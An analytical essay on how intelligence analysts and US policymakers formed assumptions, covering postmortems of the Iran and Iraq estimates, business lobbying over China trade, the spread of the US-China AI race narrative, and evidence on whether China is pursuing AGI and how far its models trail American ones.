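Anyone who writes a postmortem knows the outcome and reads the documents in order, while the analysts received them in fragments and often late. The analysts' own memories can also be wrong. When Jervis interviewed the Iran analysts, only months after some of the events, they remembered their judgements well but were often wrong about when they had made them. The China specialists who now disagree about what they expected in the 1990s are recalling a much more distant period.

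Jervis argues that the Senate committee that investigated the Iraq estimates almost always equated reasonable inferences with correct ones. Members of the British inquiry said their criticisms did not depend on hindsight, but Jervis replies that nobody would have held an inquiry if the war had gone well. If inspectors had found weapons after the invasion, the agencies would still have been wrong to overstate their confidence and rely on poor sources, but few people would have cared.

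The critics of engagement also have the advantage of hindsight. If China had held free elections in 2015, historians would probably be praising Clinton's patience, although his speeches would have contained no more evidence or deadlines than they do now. Anyone who called South Korea's Gwangju massacre a passing setback turned out to be right, because the country later became a democracy.

Jervis's two cases cannot show that the habits he describes cause failure, because analysts may have the same habits when they get things right. For this reason, he wanted the CIA to study its successes and false alarms as well as its failures. The third explanation of the China record has the same limit. To show that poor testing was to blame, someone would have to compare the beliefs about China that officials tested well with those they tested badly, and see which were more often right.

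### Failures that nobody can prevent

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. As Jervis summarises part of the argument, analysts' working theories are usually correct, and analysts do better by relying on them than by chasing exotic alternatives. But the same theories mislead them when a rival does something extraordinary.

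Suppose that nine in ten governments that obstruct weapons inspectors are hiding something (again, the figure is invented). An analyst who always assumes so will be wrong one time in ten. More imagination will help only if the evidence distinguishes the governments with nothing to hide from the rest. Otherwise, an analyst imaginative enough to recognize Saddam's bluff will also clear several governments that really are hiding weapons.

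Despite this argument, Jervis blames the Iraq analysts for errors they could have avoided, above all their excessive certainty. But the argument does mean that no reform of the agencies will remove the risk of error, so the people who use their work share the responsibility. He advises policymakers to ask how much a policy depends on the intelligence being right, and to reduce that dependence where they can.

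The United States relied heavily on the Shah of Iran as an ally and had secret posts in the country for intercepting signals from Soviet missile tests. With so much at stake, it had good reason to find out what his opponents were thinking. But according to Jervis's 1979 report, American officials limited their contacts with the opposition because they did not think more contact was worth angering him.

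## Who gains from an assumption, and how the AI race belief entered policy

American officials kept their distance from the Shah's opponents to protect a valuable ally. Some people think most wrong assumptions last because somebody gains from them in this way. A company wants the trade that a belief justifies, an expert needs visas and contacts, and an agency needs a budget. None of them has to lie. A businessman may sincerely expect trade to make China freer, but Congress hears more from him than from a jailed Chinese lawyer because he can afford a lobbyist.

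Jervis's explanation doesn't require anyone to gain from a wrong belief, since his analysts could go wrong just by reasoning as people normally do. But if interests matter, people who profit from a belief should hold it more firmly than others and drop it more easily when the profits shrink. Engagement with China fits the second prediction fairly well. Davis reports that support for it weakened largely because many companies became disappointed with the Chinese market.

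### Business and the China trade vote

In 1990 only a few dozen firms were lobbying on China's behalf. By the late 1990s, according to The Nation's *The New China Hands*, the Business Coalition for U.S.-China Trade had 800 members. The members detested the yearly review of China's trade status because it prompted embarrassing discussion of their dealings with a government that abused human rights.

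In January 2000 Clinton began an "all-out" campaign to make China's trade status permanent. According to The Washington Post's *Clinton's China Two-Step* (2000), the president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned the same day that members of Congress who opposed it would find themselves "in an unhappy situation with the business community". Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the bill, estimates in *Purchasing Power* that the business campaign cost at least $113.1 million, counting only the most prominent companies and trade associations. It also says that 79 per cent of Americans opposed giving China better trade terms that did nothing about human rights, religious freedom and labour conditions. Some of them would presumably have accepted a deal that addressed these issues.

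It is harder to establish whether the money changed what anyone believed about China. Scholars disagree even about why Clinton stopped tying trade to human rights in 1994, a change companies had lobbied for. Goldman (1995), in *Managing Policy Toward China Under Clinton*, used confidential interviews with officials and congressional staff and concluded that specific business pressure did not cause the change. Hung (2021), in *The periphery in the making of globalization*, drew on Chinese as well as American sources and argues that the Chinese state, which wanted an economy built on exports, played a significant part. Officials may not admit to giving in to lobbyists, even in confidence. An official who hears the same argument from fifty companies and comes to agree with it may also be unable to tell whether the argument or the pressure from the companies was responsible.

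In his history of engagement, Shambaugh describes an "Engagement Coalition" of officials, executives, journalists and scholars who staked their careers on the idea that contact would liberalise China. A reviewer, in a piece republished by China Heritage, objects that Shambaugh gives no figures on campaign money, lobbying or votes, and that the coalition's members wanted different things. Companies wanted market share, journalists wanted stories, and academics wanted access to archives. They could all have favoured contact with China without sharing a belief about its future.

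### What the specialists had at stake

In *Knowing the PRC*, the sociologist David McCourt draws on 135 interviews with American China experts to explain why they disagree. He sorts them into four groups, which he admits are simplifications. "Engagers" are mostly senior diplomats and academics with long personal ties to China who defend the old policy. "Strategic Competitors" think it failed. They are mostly younger, and many move between government and Washington think tanks. "Competitive Coexisters" are also younger, but they still deal with Chinese colleagues and want room for cooperation. "New Cold Warriors" see China as a rival or an enemy. McCourt thinks they can take a harder line because most are not close to the officials who run policy.

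Each group's view suits its interests. Many Engagers have spent their lives on diplomacy and exchanges, which makes it hard for them to accept that engagement failed. Strategic Competitors mostly have no such investment, and a long competition with China presumably creates plenty of work for people in their field. So interests could explain the new suspicion of China as easily as the old optimism. But beliefs can also shape careers, since someone who expects cooperation is more likely to go into exchanges, and interviews can't fully separate the two effects.

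In an interview with China-US Focus, McCourt attributes the change in US policy on China more to staffing than to the usual explanation, that experts changed their minds as China changed. The first Trump administration gave important jobs to people who already saw China as a competitor. McCourt accepts that some experts did change their minds, among them Winston Lord, a former ambassador to Beijing, but he thinks this is rare. If he is right, the government replaced one assumption with another, and evidence persuaded few people.

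In *American Hegemony and the Rise of China*, McCourt also compares the China experts with the Russia experts, noting that no large business lobby wanted good relations with Moscow and that fewer researchers had spent decades building contacts there. The Russia experts were less optimistic. This fits the interest explanation, but two countries are too few to separate the effect of a lobby from other differences, such as China's much faster growth.

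### Fewer eyes on China after 2001

An assumption can also last because nobody gains by checking it. *The China Deep Dive*, the House Intelligence Committee's 2020 review of US intelligence work on China, concluded that the agencies had treated traditional work as secondary to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The agencies had lost money and staff in the 1990s, and the billions they later received were for fighting al-Qaeda and similar groups. An ambitious officer in 2005 probably had more to gain from learning Arabic than Mandarin. The committee also asked the agencies to review programmes that were funded with counterterrorism money but served other purposes, so some people had apparently learned that the counterterrorism label attracted funds.

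The committee's staff spent hundreds of hours interviewing intelligence officers and read thousands of assessments, so the review is a good source on how the agencies used their time. It is a weaker source on what people believed in the 1990s. The committee says Western observers simply assumed China would converge with the West, but it cites Campbell and Ratner's article for this supposed consensus, and Johnston disputes the article's account of the history.

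### Pressure on the Iraq analysts

Iraq is a harder case for Jervis, because a frightening estimate suited the White House. In a 2010 letter to The New York Review of Books, he defended his view by pointing again to the foreign intelligence services that had agreed with the CIA. He added that American analysts had reached most of their conclusions before the pressure grew. The CIA had also refused to confirm a link between Saddam and terrorism, although the White House pressed for one. Jervis argued that if pressure explained the estimates, the agency would have given way on that too.

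The journalist Thomas Powers replied that Germany, which opposed the war, had warned the CIA not to trust Curveball's reports, and that Vice President Cheney had visited the agency eight times. The political scientist Daniel Nexon disputed the argument about terrorism in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012). He wrote that officials pick the fights they think they can win, so an agency that resisted pressure over terrorism might still have given in over weapons. The CIA's refusal is therefore some evidence that it could resist pressure, but much less than Jervis thought.

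Powers noted that Jervis had found no insider who would say flatly that pressure explained the estimate. A month after the exchange, Fulton Armstrong, who had been the Latin America officer on the council responsible for the estimate, came close to saying so in The New York Review of Books (2010). He wrote that the colleagues drafting it had boasted of finding an Energy Department employee who would contradict his own agency about the aluminium tubes, and of getting the State Department to put its dissent in a footnote on a lesser point.

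Armstrong heard the boasts but did not work on the estimate, though other evidence supports part of what he says. Patricia Wald, a judge who served on the presidential commission that investigated the estimates, reports in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006) that Energy Department officials doubted the tubes were for a nuclear programme. They still agreed that Iraq had restarted one, because the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. The commission found no politicisation, but the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out that the commission's report also describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball.

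The timing of changes in the Iraq estimates helps show what the pressure did. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, or bullying analysts, from indirect politicisation, or hinting at which answers will bring rewards, for example by asking the same question repeatedly. Rovner writes that analysts already suspected Iraq of keeping a few banned weapons, but that until mid-2002 they were candid about how little they knew. That October, with no new information, they estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, when no earlier estimate had gone above 100. They took the upper figure from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war.

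The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that the shift in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which still seems about right. The pressure came too late to create the belief, but it probably explains much of the agencies' certainty. It may also explain why nobody revised the estimate when inspectors found nothing. Rovner argues that the agencies had published their conclusions, so revising them would have meant publicly admitting they were wrong. Jervis himself accepted that there was "politicization late in the day".

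### How the AI race reached Washington

AI companies also gain from the belief that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the idea from 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, through warnings about the race, most of which came with a request.

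| Year | Who gave the warning | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead | Fewer restrictions |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google | China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
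| 2024 | A campaign website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | California's bill on AI safety testing, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the government's AI plan | China, more than 30 times | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, important members of the Biden administration became increasingly worried about AGI. Many in Washington then believed that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On those assumptions, keeping advanced chips from China was urgent. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what winning meant. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, said that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. He preferred Chinese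 AI to run on American chips rather than have China make its own chips.

By then the industry was also paying to spread the message. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), it still had about $51 million after sending $13 million to affiliated groups in one quarter, and its leaders call light regulation crucial in the race against China. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an affiliate's advertisement that praised a Republican candidate's support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. Viewers could not have known that AI investors had paid for it because of their views on AI law.

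### What the record proves about influence

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. We can't tell from the witness list which witnesses changed a senator's mind.

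The best-documented way the belief entered policy is through the people the Biden administration hired. Jason Matheny had worked for the 2021 commission. He, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had ties to a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or to the White House science office, where some of the main work on the 2022 chip controls began. But the administration may have hired them because it already agreed with them, as McCourt thinks Trump's did with its China staff. Philanthropy also played a part, since Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks, funded the Georgetown think tank. Now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

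The 2022 export controls cost American chipmakers sales, so industry lobbying alone probably doesn't explain them. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones. Anthropic wants them tighter, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Both camps say they want America to win, so neither has much reason to check the premise that there is a race.

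Money seems to have influenced what people concluded from the AI race more than whether they believed in it. This is also an inference, but it explains why the belief survived a change of president when the chip policy did not.

### What the belief has been used to justify

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the view that building AI even a month faster gives a country more security than any oversight that would make the AI safer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law. Five months after the House vote, Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that an offshoot of Leading the Future was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign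 for federal regulation instead of state rules.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that the argument for speed also assumes that a lead will last long enough to matter, that regulation slows companies down a good deal, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Someone could believe in the race and still doubt all three. Abiri rejects them all, but much of his evidence on the second comes from environmental rules for industries such as carmaking, which may not tell us much about AI companies. He also says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves technology companies and politicians, but he shows only that it serves them, not that this is why it persists.

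Abiri thinks the same reasoning reduces international coordination on AI to non-binding declarations. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real danger was another country setting the global standard. But Transformer also cites a report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, so the belief in a race has not ruled out talking.

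### Interested people can be right

Defenders of the race belief can reply that a company's motives don't make its claims false. A smoke alarm company profits from warning people about fires, but the danger is still real.

A speaker's motive affects how strong a claim is as evidence. In 2017 OpenAI wanted billions from the government. A company seeking that money might well have warned of a Chinese AGI project whether or not one existed, so Altman's warning was very weak evidence that it did. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If Nvidia told Congress that its sales to China were dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence, because Nvidia would lose money by saying so.

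Officials also had reasons for concern that did not come from companies. China's government had published its 2017 plan. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2020 that Chinese advances in AI called America's technological lead into question. It reported that Chinese companies were selling AI surveillance products to more than 60 countries, and that algorithms had helped pick people for detention camps in Xinjiang. These are good reasons to worry about surveillance and about losing a technological lead, but they are much weaker evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first, which the arguments about sudden and lasting dominance assume.

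People who doubt the race have interests too. Beijing would benefit if Americans relaxed, and Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, says a Chinese propaganda campaign is trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. His group would also gain if people believed this claim. Knowing who benefits therefore doesn't settle whether the race is real, and officials would have to look at what China has planned, funded and built.

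## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

People who say that China is racing to AGI usually mean that its government is trying to build AGI before the United States does, because it expects the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else. But China's leaders could want AGI without caring who gets it first, and Chinese companies could want it whatever their government thinks. As of December 2026, there is good evidence that several Chinese companies want AGI, mixed but growing evidence that China's leaders take the idea seriously, and very little evidence that the state is organising a project to beat the Americans to it.

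*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the reasoning for trying to reach AGI first the "dominance doctrine". On this view, recursive self-improvement turns a small lead in AI into a growing one, and the leader then uses its better AI to design weapons and defences that nobody else can match. A government that believed this would hurry, while one that didn't could let the Americans pay for the research and copy the results later.

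An article in Lawfare objects that "race" implies a finish line, like the Moon landing in the space race, and that AI has none. That is a fair criticism of most people who use the word, but believers in the dominance doctrine do have one in mind, the point where AI research is fully automated. To show that China is racing in this sense, someone would have to show that its leaders believe in that finish line too.

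Translation adds to the confusion. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. An official who says China should develop it may mean something much more modest than an American would by "AGI".

### The 2017 plan and the companies

The usual evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is the AI plan its cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. The plan's best-known goal, quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese AI start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in the field in 2017, up from 11 per cent in 2016. Some of that money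 was surely on its way before July, but Beijing clearly meant the plan seriously.

But the planners set targets typical of an industrial policy. They wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion in 2024 money. That was only about a fifth more than one market forecast, which already put the Chinese AI market at $155 billion in 2030. People who expect AGI to transform the economy have far larger numbers in mind. Singer and Sheehan add that in 2017 Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of specific uses, such as facial recognition and factory automation. They wanted to lead the world in AI, but it is very unlikely that they were planning a race to AGI.

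The evidence about companies is better. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an industry that talks less about AGI than its American rivals, with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg headline in which Wu calls AGI his company's primary objective. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

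Talking this way helps company leaders attract researchers and investors, so it is worth comparing their words with their spending. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April, said that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Transformer estimates that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total. The Chinese companies may sincerely want AGI, but they are probably spending too little to reach it first, perhaps because they can't spend more.

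jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. If that is right, they lack the belief that makes being first so valuable.

The Chinese government can intervene heavily in private companies. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, as Singer and Sheehan recount, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, halted Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and took board seats at some companies. If DeepSeek came close to AGI, the party could probably take control of it within weeks. This is a good reason to watch the companies, but it is only evidence of what the government could do. In the 1950s, American politicians made the mistake of assuming that the Soviets would build everything they could.

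### How much weight leaders' words deserve

Many critics of engagement think Western governments should have listened to what the party said about itself. Tanner Greer, for example, complained that Americans kept discussing China's "choice" long after the party had announced it. Their criticism suggests that leaders' declared aims deserve more weight than outsiders' theories about where their country is heading. Heuer, by contrast, gave Saddam Hussein's public statements no weight.

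A leader's statement is good evidence of an aim only if a leader with a different aim would have said something else. Document No. 9, an order to party officials, meets that test. A speech about leading the world in AI is not good evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first, because a leader without that aim could give the same speech.

Foreigners can read China's plans for using AI, but ministries and provinces also have to carry them out. The main plan, AI Plus, promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has one cautious phrase on AGI, that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

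Chan points out that the same Five-Year Plan called for "extraordinary measures" to break through US-led chip controls, and he describes the chip effort as China's own "Manhattan Project-like program". So the planners know how to order an emergency effort, and in 2026 they ordered one for chips while telling officials to explore AGI. China would need more chips to build AGI, but it would also want them for almost any other AI plan.

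Announcements since March have had much the same emphasis. In August, a vice minister said that AI was now used along most of the industrial chain, from design to maintenance, and that officials had written nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading*, 2026). *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials in September as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. A July action plan lists eight areas of work, and AGI is not one of them (Xinhua, *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development*, 2026). That omission is weak evidence, because Beijing would be very unlikely to announce a race in a document about cooperating with other countries.

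In mid-November 2026, however, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, Singer's co-author, called this the strongest language on the danger to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing AI development.

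Still, a leader who thinks of AI as a new kind of electricity has no reason to worry about its goals. The *Qiushi* article is probably the best public evidence that people near the top of the party have begun to take very powerful AI seriously. When officials in Washington came to the same view after ChatGPT, they tried to win. Officials in Beijing might do that too, or they might become more interested in limits, and the article fits either response about equally well.

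Chinese leaders' stated aims therefore give less support to the belief that China is racing to AGI than people who hold it might expect. All of these documents count as statements of those aims, and most of them are about factories, hospitals and schools.

### What China has done

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI and want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. But he also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

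The Chinese government's actions support his view, perhaps better than its documents do. According to the Brookings commentary, when the United States relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing thought AGI was a few years away and would benefit only the first country to reach it, it should have bought every chip it could. Its decision makes sense if it expects a long competition in which self-reliance matters more than speed.

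Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that neither the US nor China shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports along with their open weights. This openness is weaker evidence that China isn't racing to AGI than the H200 decision is, because a company that is behind has commercial reasons to give its models away and might stop once it was ahead.

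Singer and Sheehan's history is also evidence that China was not racing to reach AGI, at least up to 2025. They argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. The party loosens its controls when it feels technologically weak, so that companies can grow, and tightens them when it feels strong. It tightened them from 2020, believing that China had largely caught up with the United States. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders saw that they were behind, but the internet regulator's first response, in April 2023, was still a draft rule that required companies to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably not have started with such a rule. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rule in July was softer.

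If policy moves in cycles, though, the right answer may change. Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025 that China's confidence in its technology was rising while its economy was weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. They thought this made Beijing's next moves harder than ever to predict.

### How many independent witnesses?

Many specialists seem to doubt that China is racing to AGI, but several of them rely on the same few people. The Transformer article quotes Chan and Sheehan, and one of its author's collaborators is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote. Lovely and jacquesthibs also cite Sheehan. The case against Iraq had a similar weakness, since much of it came from Curveball. Nobody has suggested that Chan or Sheehan is making things up, and both work from Chinese policy documents that others can check. But if they had both missed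 something, it would be missing from most of this literature too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh addresses where the belief came from, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The journalist Derek Thompson describes something consistent with this in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). People around the AI industry often told him, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…", and then defended American strategy by reference to China. He keeps hearing the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't.

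If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the number of Americans who repeat the story adds almost no evidence for it. The story could still be true, even if a company has a stake in it.

### Several races at once

Chan and the Brookings commentary both argue that China is running several races, and that AGI is not the main one.

The race for efficiency is to get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text. Developers also store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the race for adoption, companies give models away so that others build on them. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The physical race is to put AI into cars, drones and robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

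China may be running these races partly because it lacks the chips and capital to run the American one. Chan cites both this shortage and the government's priorities. If the shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies might start huge training runs as soon as they had the chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that its priorities matter too.

Some of these races may also lead to AGI. The dominant American view is that AGI will come from training ever larger models on ever more compute. Several prominent Chinese scientists disagree, according to Transformer. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If Chinese officials accept that theory, their spending on robots is partly spending on AGI. An American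 who takes the absence of giant data centres as proof that China has no interest in AGI would be mirror-imaging.

### A commissioner's claim

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose staff had studied China's surprise weapons, made a race to AGI its first recommendation to Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program". Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report, including Aaron Friedberg, who had written that Washington got China wrong.

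One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes for support. The commissioners mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely added that this doesn't prove China isn't racing. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

There might be evidence that the public can't see. The commission received classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex. The examples it gives of briefing topics include Taiwan, Hong Kong, European views of China and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not Chinese AI developers. These are only examples, so such evidence might still exist.

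The lack of evidence in the public report is still some evidence that China is not racing to AGI, because the commissioners wanted this programme and had every reason to print support for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would have found and printed evidence of a race 60 per cent of the time if China were racing, and 10 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it were not. The chance of their printing none is then 40 per cent if China is racing and 90 per cent if it is not. Someone who began with a 50 per cent estimate of a race should lower it to about 31 per cent, which is still too high to justify dropping the subject.

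The recommendation doesn't strictly depend on Helberg's claim, because Congress could decide that the United States should have AGI first whatever China is doing. But Congress would then need another reason to hurry, since it is hard to justify taking risks to beat a rival who isn't competing.

The commission also defined AGI so loosely that nobody could say who had reached it. It described AGI as "as good as or better than" human capabilities, but also said it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely points out that a system could easily meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

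### What would settle it

Lovely does not say what would count as racing. A reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Obsolete reprinted, comes closer to doing so. Gwern cites Steve Hsu, who had met investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024. Hsu reported that nobody there would risk spending a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit support from the very top. He also reported that the people he met had no interest in an AI arms race and were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. The report is second-hand and two years old. But Gwern describes Hsu as someone who usually talks up Chinese science, so he had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese project.

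Hsu's remark suggests that China would be racing in the full sense if its top leaders ordered or paid for training runs on that scale at a few chosen developers. A billion-dollar run is no longer enough evidence by itself, because Alibaba could now afford to do one for ordinary commercial reasons.

Several kinds of evidence would show whether China had crossed that threshold.

| Indicator | What a state project would probably involve | What was visible by late 2026 |
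|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A large central budget for a few AGI developers | A $138 billion state venture fund, with robotics and other physical AI a key target (Chan) |
| Pooled compute | Officials moving chips from many users to one or two developers | No concerted move to centralise compute (Transformer); more than 70 "computing corridors" around national hubs (Xinhua) |
| Nationalised labs | The state taking over or merging the leading developers, and more secrecy | Leading developers still run as companies and still publish many models |
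| Leadership documents | Orders to officials that name AGI as a goal, with a date | "Explore development paths" in the Five-Year Plan; the *Qiushi* warning |

Pooled compute is probably the most useful of these. Transformer calls it a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort on the American model. That may be slightly too strong, but a country short of chips would need to pool them more than the United States does. China's total capacity for AI computing had reached 2,185 exaFLOPS by the end of June 2026 (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). The computing corridors are ambiguous evidence of pooling, because a network linking the hubs could serve thousands of factories or become the first stage of a national pool. Who gets to use the network should help show which it is.

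Budgets and documents are easier to hide, though an order that thousands of people must carry out tends to leak, as Document No. 9 did. A project similar to American ones would also need data centres that draw as much power as a city, which satellites can photograph. Roland Inlow looked for construction workers in the Soviet Union for much the same reason. A small secret project that relied on clever algorithms would be far harder to find.

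### How the belief could come true

Even if China is not racing now, American policy could persuade it to start. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of a race itself. Rendall and colleagues now warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative becomes widely accepted. In that case, the United States would announce a race, Chinese leaders would conclude that they could not risk losing it, and they would start the project Americans had been warning about.

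In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

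China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in chips by 2030. But Chan says that American controls, under the first Trump administration and then in 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated the effort. Foreign pressure helped turn a long-standing industrial policy into something like a wartime project. It could do the same for AGI, which the Five-Year Plan already mentions.

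The warning has a weakness, though, because rapid AI progress might lead Beijing to start an AGI project even if Washington avoids provocative language. ChatGPT alarmed Chinese leaders more than any speech had, and it was not released to provoke them. To tell afterwards whether AI progress or American rhetoric had caused such a project, an observer would need to know what reasons Chinese officials gave one another at the time. American conduct has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to a race would not have loosened its export controls on the H200 chip.

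Gwern thinks that if Americans accept all this and race anyway, the United States would have a year or two at most before China had AGI too. The United States would quite likely win if only one side had been trying, even if it provoked China into racing. But its victory would show Chinese leaders that AGI was possible and that they had made a terrible mistake, and they would then put everything into catching up. Gwern asks what the United States would do with its lead.

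## How far behind are Chinese AI developers?

In the warning, Gwern supposes that the United States might reach AGI a year or two before China. Recent estimates of the capability gap, or how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, are mostly shorter, ranging from about one to eight months. In late 2026 the gap is probably four to nine months on broad tests of ability, and it is close to zero on some kinds of everyday coding.

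### How to count the months

Analysts measure the gap by picking a test score and counting the time between the releases of the first American and first Chinese models to reach it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months.

Epoch scores models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number. For each day, its analysts take the best Chinese score and measure how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. American companies made every model at the frontier in that time.

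The most recent example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early benchmark results to estimate the model's ECI at about 155.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored slightly lower, 161 days earlier and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored higher, 133 days earlier. By this estimate, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

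That range understates the uncertainty. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval covers nearly four months of progress, and the true gap could have been about three to seven months.

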